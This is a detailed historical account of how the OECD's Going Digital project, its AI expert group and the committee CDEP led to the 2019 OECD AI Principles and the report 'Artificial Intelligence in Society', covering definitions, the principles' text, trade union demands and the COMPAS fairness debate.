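# The OECD Going Digital project, the report "Artificial Intelligence in Society" and the OECD AI Principles

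## The Going Digital project and its early work on AI, 2016 to May 2018

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that compares national policies, gathers statistics and drafts common standards for governments. It had 35 member countries at the start of 2017 and 36 by May 2019. In January 2017 the OECD launched Going Digital, a project on how digital technology changes economies and how governments should respond. In May 2019 its governing Council adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles, and a month later the G20 drew its own AI principles from that text.

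OECD staff were already discussing a possible Recommendation on AI two months before the Going Digital project began. The project then gave that work a larger audience and a place in a report to ministers. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) both led the project and proposed the Recommendation, but the papers of 2016 to 2018 do not show that Going Digital produced the AI Principles.

### How the OECD makes a Recommendation

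Every member country has a seat on the Council, which makes the OECD's formal decisions and meets once a year at the level of ministers. Committees of national officials do the work in each policy field, from tax to education. The permanent staff, called the Secretariat, drafts most of the papers and answers to a Secretary-General. Many committee papers are initially restricted to governments, and the OECD can publish them only after a committee declassifies them. A published text can therefore be dated well after the work it describes.

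The OECD has built up around 460 legal instruments since 1961. According to the notes attached to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Decision of the Council is legally binding on every member that does not abstain, while a Recommendation is not legally binding. A country that adheres to a Recommendation, whether or not it is an OECD member, makes a political commitment to its principles and is expected to do its best to carry them out. A committee proposes the text and the Council adopts it. The Council can then instruct the committee to report back on what countries have done, as it did with AI.

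CDEP had long produced this kind of "soft law". The OECD's *Going Digital* (2017), the note that introduced the project, lists the committee's earlier texts on privacy (1980, revised in 2013), data flows across borders (1985), security (1992 and several later versions), cryptography (1997) and internet policy making (2011). The privacy guidelines matter most here because people who wanted OECD rules for AI repeatedly cited them.

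Outside groups also advise the OECD through formal committees. Business and trade unions have had theirs since the organisation's early days. Civil society and the internet's technical community gained theirs, which cover CDEP's field, at a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008, according to *Going Digital in a Multilateral World* (2018), the project's interim report to ministers. All four groups spoke at the October 2017 AI conference.

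### Going Digital and its three pillars

The project grew out of the Cancún Declaration of June 2016. In it, ministers and senior representatives from 41 countries and the European Union promised to preserve an open internet, close digital divides and promote digital skills. The OECD interim report breaks the declaration down into eight commitments, none of which concerns AI. They cover topics such as broadband, technical standards, privacy strategies and e-commerce.

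The OECD launched Going Digital in Berlin in January 2017 as a two-year project. In the OECD launch note, its staff complained of a gap between "Technology 4.0" and "Policy 1.0". They said governments were applying rules from an analogue age and each ministry was deciding alone. For example, they said, a transport ministry that restricts ride-sharing may cut people without cars off from jobs and undermine policies to support the elderly. The project was to develop an integrated policy framework that would let a government check whether its digital policies fit together across ministries. By May 2018 the draft framework covered access, use, innovation, trust, jobs, well-being, digital government and national strategy. According to Digital Watch's session report, *OECD Project going digital* (2017), project coordinator Molly Lesher said the project's goals were to understand the transformation,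 equip policymakers with tools and narrow the gap between technology and policy.

Fourteen committees took part. CDEP led, and the others covered competition, consumer policy, industry, insurance and pensions, financial markets, tax, science and technology, statistics, economic policy, education, employment, public governance and trade. Together they planned more than 80 reports, workshops and other activities, with a final synthesis report due in March 2019. Annex I of the OECD interim report sorts all this into three pillars:

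- Pillar 1, horizontal activities, held the work that concerned every policy area: the integrated framework itself, a set of foresight scenarios, and an analysis of seven "vectors" of digital transformation, meaning general properties such as the ability of a digital firm to grow fast without acquiring many physical assets.
- Pillar 2, committee-specific work, held whatever each committee was doing on digital matters within its own programme of work for 2017-18.
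- Pillar 3, cross-cutting modules, held closer studies of questions that several committees shared. The four modules dealt with jobs and skills; productivity, competition and market openness; well-being; and measurement.

AI had no module of its own in 2018, and none of the five candidate modules in the launch note was devoted to it. The note mentions AI only in passing, for instance in a footnote that lists it as one of several enabling technologies, and in a question about how to weigh machine learning against ethical, legal and political concerns.

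Annex I also lists outputs "beyond the book", including national roundtables, an online toolkit and "one or more possible OECD Council Recommendations". It does not say what the Recommendations would cover. The phrase would have fitted the work of several of the fourteen committees, and the launch note had already invited each policy area to produce recommendations, so it is weak evidence that the OECD was already planning the 2019 Recommendation on AI. Stronger evidence of an early plan on AI comes from outside the project.

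### The foresight forum of November 2016

Every two years CDEP held a Technology Foresight Forum, where outside experts briefed national delegates on a new technology. The forum covered cloud computing in 2009, big data in 2012 and the Internet of Things in 2014. The member countries chose AI for 2016, "with strong support" from Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016).

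The forum lasted half a day on 17 November 2016. Speakers came from IBM, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, from universities and from the Japanese government. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) identifies transparency as one of the strongest themes. Participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to question the result. Others objected that machine-generated code soon becomes too complex for anyone to read, and proposed "reasonable transparency" or "explainability" as more useful aims. Participants also discussed at length "ethics by design", who pays when a driverless car causes an accident, and the possibility that a few rich companies and governments would take most of the gains.

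The speakers' predictions about jobs varied enormously. They also disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human being. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, called it a myth, because no system can search through every possible action and because its designers limit what it can do. Several participants thought that policymakers still could not ignore the possibility.

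They did encourage the OECD to write general guidelines for AI. Anne Carblanc, who headed the Secretariat's digital economy division, closed the meeting with a timetable. The OECD would do analytical work in 2017 and bring stakeholders together that September. Then, if CDEP's members agreed, it could consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation on AI during 2018.

This timetable is the best single piece of evidence about the order of events. The summary dates from 10 February 2017, a few weeks after the project's Berlin launch, but it gives the next steps as Carblanc set them out in November, without mentioning Going Digital. CDEP followed roughly those steps, though it ran late.

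### Japan's part

Japan had been pressing the subject of AI since April 2016, when it hosted the technology ministers of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister of internal affairs and communications, brought draft principles for AI research and development to the meeting.

It is less clear how far the other six countries supported her. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, told the November forum that they had agreed to her proposal to convene stakeholders and formulate principles. The OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of its 2019 report on AI, says only that she "presented and discussed" the principles. Masahiko Tominaga, a vice-minister in the same ministry, also later made a weaker claim than Hirano, saying that Japan had suggested that the G7 take the lead, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial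 Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). In the OECD's account of their joint declaration, the ministers agreed to promote research in fields including AI and to consider its wider effects, but the account does not mention principles. It seems safest to credit Japan with proposing principles and to treat the G7's agreement to write them as Hirano's interpretation.

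Hirano listed the draft's eight principles (transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability) and explained that Japan had modelled them on the OECD privacy guidelines, whose form CDEP had invented. By the end of 2017 the ministry had added a ninth principle, collaboration, and stressed that its guidelines were non-binding.

Japan's support for the OECD's own work is better documented than the G7 episode. At the November forum, Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, thanked the ministry for encouraging the organisation to look at AI policy. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides on Japan's AI efforts, described the 2017 conference as an OECD event held "with" the ministry. The ministry and the OECD also ran a joint session in December 2017 at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations gathering. One of the session's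 proposers, Yuki Yokomori, was a ministry official on secondment to the OECD (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI*, 2017). Perset, Nishigata and Aranda again thanked the ministry for its support in the 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The OECD's papers thank no other government as regularly, although others also cared about AI in these years.

### The conference of October 2017

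Carblanc's stakeholder meeting, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", took place in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, a month later than planned. By then the G7 had become its second sponsor. G7 ministers had met in Turin in September, declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI and asked the OECD to help take the discussion further.

The conference had also become a Going Digital event. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article written for the occasion, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General called AI "a key component" of the project and presented the conference as part of it (Frantz, 2017). *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, a blog post by Zahn, a former OECD consultant, described the event in the same way. These are the clearest statements from the period that AI belonged to Going Digital, but both were written for a general audience, and the idea of such a meeting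 predated the project.

More than 40 speakers took part, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov gave the opening remarks. The first session drew on the *Digital Economy Outlook 2017*, then the latest edition of a survey that covers "emerging opportunities and challenges in the digital economy" (OECD, 2017, foreword). *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018) later listed the Outlook's treatment of emerging technologies among the OECD's first work on AI, along with the forum and the conference. The Outlook's passages on AI covered machine learning, big data and uses of AI in transport and health, as well as concerns about bias, accountability and the transparency of algorithms.

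Company representatives warned governments against writing rules for science-fiction scenarios, and speakers on safety, security and privacy thought existing frameworks still contained useful concepts, even if they needed changes. The civil society council's delegate, Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further and urged the OECD to develop a comprehensive AI framework similar to the privacy guidelines, as CSISAC (2017) reported. The trade unions asked for ethical and operational standards and for a "just transition" for workers. TUAC (2017) also called on the OECD to use Going Digital to bring other policy areas into the AI discussion, so that economic and social policy would shape the technology together.

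The OECD published its conference summary, *AI*, a paper of about 33 pages, only in August 2018. Its main conclusion, according to the abstract, was "broad agreement" that AI was moving fast enough to require national and international policy frameworks involving every group concerned. Policy should help firms and public bodies adopt AI to support growth, jobs and skills, and should set safeguards to keep AI human-centric and its benefits widely spread. The main worries were transparency and oversight, discrimination by algorithms, abuses of privacy, and new questions of liability, security and safety.

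OECD staff were moving towards a legal instrument, which would go further than the agreement on "frameworks". In December 2017 Karine Perset, an OECD policy analyst, told the joint session with Japan that CDEP was beginning its analytical work and planned to consider high-level principles for AI, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI* (2017). Carblanc had scheduled that analysis for 2017, so it was starting about a year late.

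### AI in the interim report of May 2018

Ministers received the interim report for their meeting of 30 and 31 May 2018. Annex III lists what the project had delivered so far. The first entry under Pillar 2 is an examination of AI's possible impacts and of "how the OECD may help develop a human-centred approach". Dozens of other entries follow, on subjects including rural broadband and satellite networks. Most have a document number or a link, but the AI entry has neither, probably because the OECD had not yet published its conference summary. Other entries touch on AI without naming it, including driverless road freight and automated pension advice under Pillar 2, and collusion between pricing algorithms under Pillar 3.

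AI's placement under Pillar 2 undercuts Frantz's description of it as a "key component", or at least narrows it. The placement means that a committee was doing the AI work anyway as part of its own programme, and the project then counted that work among its results. The fourteen committees did not study AI jointly, as they did jobs and measurement.

In the body of the OECD interim report, a two-page box covers AI and blockchain. The box notes that no definition of AI is universally accepted and borrows one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who defined AI as the activity of making machines intelligent, and intelligence as what allows an entity "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". This definition is broad enough to cover both a chess program and a self-driving car, because it doesn't require human likeness or a particular technique. The box also distinguishes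 applied AI, which was already in use, from a hypothetical general intelligence.

On the benefits, ministers read that AI could raise productivity, make decisions more efficient, lower costs and help scientists with problems of health, transport and the environment. A paragraph nearby adds that up to 30% of inventions for medical diagnosis contained some AI component. The policy questions take up about as much room:

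- how to help workers whose tasks AI replaces or changes;
- how to ensure transparency and democratic oversight of decisions about people, such as a refusal of credit;
- how to prevent bias, discrimination and abuses of privacy;
- whether pricing algorithms could let firms collude without any agreement between them;
- who is responsible and liable when something goes wrong, and how to keep systems secure and safe;
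- how to share the gains fairly.

Nearly all of this had come up at the 2016 forum. The sentence in the box that gives examples of AI, from speech recognition to self-driving cars, matches one in the forum's summary word for word. The box cites the *Digital Economy Outlook 2017* and the Secretariat as its sources, so the wording may have come through the Outlook. Either way, where borrowing can be traced, Going Digital drew on CDEP's AI work.

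The box proposes no AI principles. Its AI half ends with the open questions, while its blockchain half ends by recommending international co-operation and offering the OECD's help. But that same month, CDEP decided to form a group of experts to scope AI principles, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019.

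## How the expert group's proposals became the OECD Recommendation, May 2018 to May 2019

CDEP gave the new group a narrow task: to "scope" principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage its adoption. The group was informal, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), a handbook for the expert network that succeeded it. It could propose wording, but CDEP's government delegates would settle the draft. (OECD documents call the group AIGO, an acronym that the organisation has since reused for a different body.)

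### Three strands of AI work

By the autumn of 2018 the Secretariat was running three strands of work on AI, which Perset and Nishigata described to a network of parliamentarians on 10 October:

- an analytical report, "AI in Society", to explain the technology, map its economic and social effects and help keep discussions in different international bodies consistent;
- a policy observatory, planned for 2019, to collect evidence on public policies for AI and draw outside groups into the debate;
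- the scoping of principles, which was the expert group's job.

The staff's heading for the third strand ended "in view of OECD Council Recommendation on AI?", with a question mark. Five months after CDEP's decision, they were evidently not yet presenting a Recommendation as certain. The trade unions' advisory committee, TUAC, was less cautious in its report on the group's first meeting, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which described the OECD as moving towards a Recommendation in 2019.

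In the October slides, Perset and Nishigata sorted the policy issues that AI raises under seven headings from the Going Digital framework, such as access (to data and computing power), jobs, trust and market openness. The project therefore gave the AI work at least a checklist. They did not apply the headings to the principles, for which they planned a different structure.

Whether the expert group itself belonged to Going Digital is less clear. The World Privacy Forum's meeting notice, *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*, describes the group as crafting guidelines "as part of the OECD Going Digital". This description carries some weight because the forum's director was a member of the group. However, the history the OECD attached to the Recommendation credits CDEP and never names the project, although it links to the membership list through the Going Digital pages of the OECD website. The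 observatory has a firmer connection to the project. TUAC reported in 2018 that the observatory would be a pillar of the project's second phase, and the OECD's *Overview and agenda* (2020), written for the first meeting of the later expert network, confirms that it became part of a pillar.

### The members of the expert group

National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the experts, and the Secretariat invited the rest. The final list, which the OECD later published on its AI website, has 55 members:

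| Delegation | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 | Mostly officials, with some academics |
| European Commission | 2 | Officials |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 | Technology companies, including IBM and Microsoft |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 | TUAC's own staff and UNI Global Union |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center and CSISAC's secretary |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | IEEE, the engineers' association |
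| Invited experts | 13 | AI laboratories, universities, UNESCO and others |

Governments and the Commission therefore held 60% of the places. Twenty of the 36 OECD members sent someone, as did Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which were not members. Some people in the national delegations were not government officials. Slovenia sent an AI researcher, and Japan sent two professors, including Susumu Hirano, who had presented Japan's draft principles to the 2016 forum.

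The invited experts included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics team at Google's DeepMind. Two came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Five of the invited experts worked for AI laboratories or technology firms, so the technology industry's presence extended beyond the four business seats. The unions had two seats in all. The list gives no employer for two of the business members, but they probably came from Facebook and Google, since the United States Council for International Business named experts from both companies, alongside IBM and Microsoft, in a report on a later CDEP meeting (USCIB).

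Wonki Min, a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry, chaired both the expert group, which proposed the principles, and CDEP, the committee that would rule on them. Pam Dixon, the World Privacy Forum's director, also sat in the expert group and attended CDEP's meetings as a delegate. This overlap probably helped the text move quickly, but it also makes the experts' ideas harder to separate from the governments'.

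Japanese officials have since presented three Japanese texts as input to CDEP and the expert group, in slides hosted by Japan's internet registry (JPNIC (2025)): the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI development (July 2017), its draft principles for the use of AI (August 2018), and the Cabinet Office's principles for a human-centred AI society (March 2019). The first two could have influenced the experts, and Hirano was there to argue for them. The Cabinet Office finished its principles after the group had completed its work in February, though an earlier draft may have circulated.

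### Four meetings and two definitions

The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. It met there again in November and set up two subgroups that month. The third meeting took place at MIT in mid-January 2019, alongside a congress on AI policy. The fourth and last was at the World Government Summit in Dubai, from 7 to 9 February according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*.

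One subgroup considered what AI is. Its moderators were Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The other subgroup described the life of an AI system from design to retirement, under Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, the French computer science institute. Eight people from outside the expert group helped the subgroups, including the chair of the AI committee at the International Organization for Standardization.

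The first subgroup wanted a technically accurate, easily understood description that would not go out of date when techniques changed. It chose to describe an "AI system" rather than "AI" because, the OECD later explained, a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. It started from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an intelligent agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *The technical landscape*, the chapter of the OECD's 2019 AI report that presents the group's work, describes three main elements of an AI system. Sensors collect data from an environment, "operational logic" turns the data into an output, and actuators use the output to change the environment. Machines or people can do the sensing and acting.

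A credit-scoring system, for example, takes in rules that people have written and data on who repaid past loans. It uses them to build a statistical model, which produces a score for a new applicant. The score is a recommendation, and it influences the environment because a bank uses it to grant or refuse a loan. A program that plays Go also fits the description, but its environment is virtual and the program can observe all of it.

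The 2019 Recommendation contains a shorter version of this description. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and adds that systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. Both statements match the chapter's wording almost exactly. The Recommendation omits the sentence between them, which explains how a system uses human or machine inputs to perceive its environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model and draws inferences from the model. The omission made the definition easier to quote, but also so broad that it could cover a good deal of ordinary software. The OECD restored inputs and inference to the definition in 2023.

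The second subgroup's work went into the Recommendation with fewer changes. The subgroup had divided the AI system lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The Recommendation keeps these phases and the remark that developers often repeat them and need not follow them in order. It shortens "model building and interpretation" to "model building" and omits the explanations of each phase.

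Governments, however, gave the lifecycle a bigger role than it has in the chapter, where it is a descriptive aid that does not "propose prescriptive actions". In the Recommendation, it determines who has responsibilities and for how long. "AI actors" are those who play an active role in the lifecycle, including organisations that only deploy or operate a system. They should respect human rights throughout the lifecycle and manage risks in each phase. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program is therefore an AI actor, as is the firm that wrote it.

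The chapter dates the group's approval of its diagrams to February 2019, but the chapter itself was published in June, after the Council had adopted the Recommendation, so its wording may have been adjusted to match. The comparison still supports the view that the experts supplied the definitions, because the chapter gives the fuller account and credits it to them.

### From Dubai to the Council

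The experts' final document went to CDEP, which consulted other OECD bodies and developed the draft Recommendation. The committee approved it at a special meeting in Paris on 14 and 15 March 2019, within five weeks of the Dubai meeting. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, thought the final version was strong on human rights and privacy, and wondered whether it would match the influence of the OECD's privacy guidelines.

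OECD documents differ on how much of the draft came from the experts. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the 28-page paper on the group's deliberations, came out only in November 2019 (OECD (2019)). Its abstract says that the work "informed" the draft Recommendation (OECD). The official history describes CDEP as "drawing on" the group's output, and the OECD overview of 2020 goes furthest, saying that the group's proposal "formed the basis" for the principles. The overview also introduced a new network modelled on the group, which gave the OECD a reason to be generous about the group's role. "Drawing on" seems the fairest description because it leaves room for the committee's own drafting.

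In October 2018, Perset and Nishigata expected the principles to have three parts: general principles, such as human values and transparency; operational principles for designing, developing and running AI; and principles for government policy. The adopted text has two parts, one for everyone involved with AI and one for governments. Its principle on robustness and safety includes much of what one would expect under the operational heading, such as traceability and risk management. It is unclear from the official history whether the experts or CDEP merged the parts, or what each contributed to individual principles.

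The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, at its annual meeting of ministers in Paris. All 36 OECD members adhered, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD announcement in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The same ministers failed to agree on a joint declaration (TUAC, 2019), so their agreement on AI could not be taken for granted. It was probably easier to reach because the text was non-binding and CDEP had finished negotiating it two months earlier.

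Fiona Alexander, a senior official at the US Department of Commerce who had sat in the expert group, described her government's reasons for signing. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), she wrote that the text fitted the president's executive order on AI, and that the United States could use the OECD to promote a "pro-innovation agenda" among countries with shared democratic values.

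### The text of 2019

The preamble places the Recommendation among older OECD standards on privacy, cryptography, digital security and consumer protection. It also cites the 2016 Cancún Declaration, which led to the Going Digital project, but does not mention the project itself.

Five principles follow, which readers are to take as a whole:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Stakeholders should pursue AI that benefits people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
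2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should put safeguards in place, such as "capacity for human determination".
3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should help people to understand AI in general, to know when they are dealing with it, and to understand an outcome that affects them. Anyone whom an outcome harms should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.
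4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly under normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable safety risks. AI actors should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a result, and should manage risks continuously.
5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

The first principle uses the term "stakeholders", which covers everyone whom AI affects. The duties in the other four fall on AI actors. Those four also contain the qualification "consistent with the state of art", usually next to a reference to context. The qualification makes sense for explainability, since nobody can demand an explanation that no known method can produce, but a company can also use it to argue for doing little. USCIB (2019) praised the principles because they "are not prescriptive".

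The five recommendations to governments aim to promote AI as much as to control it. Governments should consider long-term public investment in research, including research on AI's social and legal implications, and in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy. They should foster a digital ecosystem, meaning the infrastructure and the means of sharing knowledge that developers need. Data trusts are one possible way to share data safely. Governments should also help systems move from research into use, for example by letting developers test them in a controlled environment, and should review their regulations to encourage innovation and competition. The fourth recommendation concerns skills and jobs, and the fifth concerns international co-operation, including work on global technical standards and on ways to measure progress. Governments should give special attention to small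 and medium-sized firms in all five areas.

### What the trade unions asked for and what they got

TUAC had published its first priorities on AI in November 2017, and set them out in more detail after the first meeting of the expert group. It complained that many policy proposals began and ended with education and training, and that some debates ignored collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition altogether. Its list had nine demands, most of which have at least an echo in the Recommendation:

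| TUAC's demand in 2018 | Nearest provision in 2019 | Missing from the 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human command over AI, a right of explanation, no "humanised" machines | Human determination as an example of a safeguard; information for understanding and challenging outcomes | A firm rule of human command; any bar on humanising AI |
| Transition strategies, with money behind them | A "fair transition", with training and support for displaced workers | A commitment to fund it |
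| A say for unions and employers, and collective bargaining | "Social dialogue" and "internationally recognised labour rights" | Any explicit mention of bargaining |
| Lifelong training, with unions helping to run it | Training throughout working life | A role for unions in running it |
| Good data, privacy assessments, attention to data ownership | Representative datasets that respect privacy | Data ownership |
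| Audits for bias and security; work on liability and on health and safety | Risk management, traceability and worker safety | Audits and liability |
| Public research funding and regional clusters | Public investment in research, which governments "should consider" | Regional clusters |
| Incentives for simulation and validation, and a duty to use them in tests | Testing in controlled environments | The duty |
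| Common operational, legal and ethical standards | Shared principles and global technical standards | Common legal rules |

The unions had asked for requirements for human command, which would keep a person in charge of the machine, but they got much less. Under the Recommendation, AI actors need only adopt safeguards that suit the context, and human determination is one example of such a safeguard. The provisions on explanation come closer to TUAC's demand, although a non-binding text cannot create a right to an explanation.

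TUAC wanted unions to bargain over AI itself, but the Recommendation contains no such provision. Its second principle does say that AI actors should respect "internationally recognised labour rights". These normally include collective bargaining, which the International Labour Organization's 1998 declaration lists as fundamental. An employer that uses AI to manage staff is an AI actor, so under this principle it should not use AI to undermine bargaining. The Recommendation also says governments should use "social dialogue" to secure a fair transition, but that term can mean mere consultation between governments, employers and unions.

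In 2017 TUAC had asked for a "just transition", a term that unions had developed for climate policy and that later appeared in the Paris climate agreement. The Recommendation instead uses "fair transition", without the set of principles that unions attach to the older term. Its wording on work is still firmer than much of the surrounding text. Governments "should take steps" to ensure the transition, whereas they need only "consider" investing in research.

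TUAC may not deserve all the credit for these passages. Germany's member of the expert group came from its labour ministry, and the preamble cites a 2016 statement on labour markets by OECD employment ministers. TUAC welcomed the Recommendation on the day it was adopted, in *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*. It was pleased that the principles recognised unions as stakeholders, though they do so only through a definition broad enough to include them. It also asked for a seat at the planned observatory, better protection of workers' data, and stronger rights to bargain and to share in company decisions about AI.

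## The report "Artificial Intelligence in Society" and its links with Going Digital

The OECD published *Artificial Intelligence in Society* in June 2019, the month after the Council adopted the Recommendation. The Secretariat had been preparing this analytical report alongside the expert group's work on principles.

Karine Perset, Nobuhisa Nishigata and Luis Aranda of the Secretariat were the core authors. A policy research group at MIT wrote the section on transport. Other outside contributors included University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb, researchers from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, TUAC, and Joanna Bryson, who had called general intelligence a myth at the 2016 forum.

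### The five chapters

Chapter 1 explains the technology. It traces AI's history from Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether machines can think to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It then presents the expert group's description of an AI system, which separates building a model from using it. The distinction is useful because things can go wrong at either stage. For example, a bank may clean up the data behind its credit scores but still use the scores carelessly. Perset and colleagues add that it is sometimes possible to explain why a system made a recommendation, but in other cases an explanation is "almost impossible".

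Chapter 2, on economics, treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction, which it defines as using data to fill in missing information. This definition includes medical diagnosis and speech transcription. As machine prediction gets cheaper, it replaces human prediction and raises the value of data, action, and judgment about which results are worth having. Similarly, when coffee gets cheaper, people drink less tea and buy more cream. The gains may take time, since firms must first digitise their work, reorganise, and hire people who can use data.

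The chapter also describes the market for AI investment as the OECD saw it in 2019. Private equity investment in AI start-ups doubled between 2016 and 2017, to USD 16 billion. AI start-ups received about 12% of all private equity investment in start-ups in the first half of 2018, up from 3% in 2011. American firms had received two-thirds of the money since 2011, but the Chinese share rose from 3% in 2015 to 36% in 2017.

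These are estimates based on Crunchbase, a commercial database. Perset and colleagues identified some of the start-ups by keywords in their self-descriptions, and warned that companies had a growing incentive to describe themselves as AI companies. They also had to estimate the size of about a quarter of the deals. One investment of USD 3 billion, in the Chinese content-recommendation company Toutiao, made up nearly a fifth of the 2017 total. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than any single year's figure.

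Chapter 3 covers ten areas of application: transport, agriculture, finance, marketing, science, health, criminal justice, security, the public sector, and augmented and virtual reality. The quality of its evidence varies. The health section cites a study in which an algorithm trained on more than 100,000 images outperformed 58 dermatologists at detecting skin cancer, whereas the table of agricultural start-ups relies on the companies' own websites.

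Chapter 4 deals with public policy. Its first half follows the five principles of the Recommendation in order, and its second half covers the policies that governments need, such as research funding, access to data and help for workers who change jobs.

Chapter 5 surveys national strategies, international initiatives and more than two dozen sets of AI guidelines from companies, engineers, academics, governments and unions. The guidelines include both drafts from Japan's communications ministry. Perset and colleagues found that most governments wanted AI mainly for productivity and competitiveness. They did not judge whether the strategies worked, which would have been hard in 2019 because governments had only begun to carry them out.

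### From a risk score to a principle

The report's section on criminal justice shows how its evidence connects with the principles. Courts in some parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica tested it and, as Perset and colleagues report, found its predictions 60% accurate across all crimes but only 20% accurate for violent crime. COMPAS also wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white defendants. Other researchers disputed ProPublica's statistics, and outsiders could not settle the dispute by inspecting the code because it is proprietary.

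Opponents of COMPAS argued in court that this secrecy violated defendants' right to due process. Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless allowed judges to use the program in sentencing, provided that it only assists them and they keep full discretion.

Another study in the same section is more favourable to algorithms. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm to predict which defendants would commit a crime or try to avoid court while awaiting trial. They found that it could considerably reduce imprisonment and racial disparities, partly because judges seemed distracted by information that did not help with the prediction.

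Chapter 4 explains that disputes like the one over COMPAS are hard to resolve because a program cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose that 50 out of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Equalising these error rates would make the groups unequal on at least one of the first two measures. Perset and colleagues argue that policy should inform the choice between measures instead of leaving it to designers alone.

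"Artificial Intelligence in Society" expresses doubt that publishing code would improve transparency much, since many systems are too complex for the code to be meaningful and publishing it could expose trade secrets. A more limited explanation is usually enough. It could list the main factors in a decision, show whether a particular factor decided the outcome, or explain why two similar cases had different outcomes. Explanations cost money and can reduce accuracy, but the report suggests that predicting reoffending may be a case for simple models whose errors people can detect. It also calls for a human "in the loop" for decisions this serious, along with the ordinary right of appeal.

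The third principle of the Recommendation, on transparency and explainability, closely matches this advice, since a company can give people the information they need to challenge an outcome without publishing its code. The second principle gives the capacity for human determination as an example of a safeguard, which fits Wisconsin's condition that the judge must decide. But that principle does not specify which definition of fairness to use, so a court could accept it and still face the argument over COMPAS. The match is partly by design, because "Artificial Intelligence in Society" arranges the chapter under the principles' headings. It is therefore better evidence of what the principles mean in practice than of where they came from.

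### Which report came first

Going Digital ended its first phase with a report of its own, *Going Digital: Shaping Policies, Improving Lives*. Since this came out before the AI report, one might assume that the project fed the AI report. The AI report's foreword describes the opposite. According to the OECD, the AI report builds on the 2017 conference, the expert group's discussions and the Recommendation, and "in turn" it contributed to Going Digital and to the project's final report. The dates complicate this account too:

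| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2018 | OECD staff present an outline of the "forthcoming" AI report |
| 7 January 2019 | CDEP declassifies the project's final report |
| Mid-January to 9 February | The expert group holds its last two meetings |
| 11–12 March | A summit concludes the project's first phase |
| 14–15 March | CDEP approves the draft Recommendation |
| 10 April | CDEP declassifies the AI report |
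| 22 May | The Council adopts the Recommendation |
| June | The OECD publishes the AI report |

The finished AI report cannot have contributed to a publication that CDEP had cleared three months earlier, but a draft could have. A draft probably existed by then, because the investment data date from July 2018 and a passage in chapter 5 still refers to Japan's "upcoming" presidency of the G20, which began in December 2018. The draft did change before publication. The outline by Perset and Nishigata had a chapter on measurement and none on applications, whereas the published report covers measurement in only part of the economics chapter.

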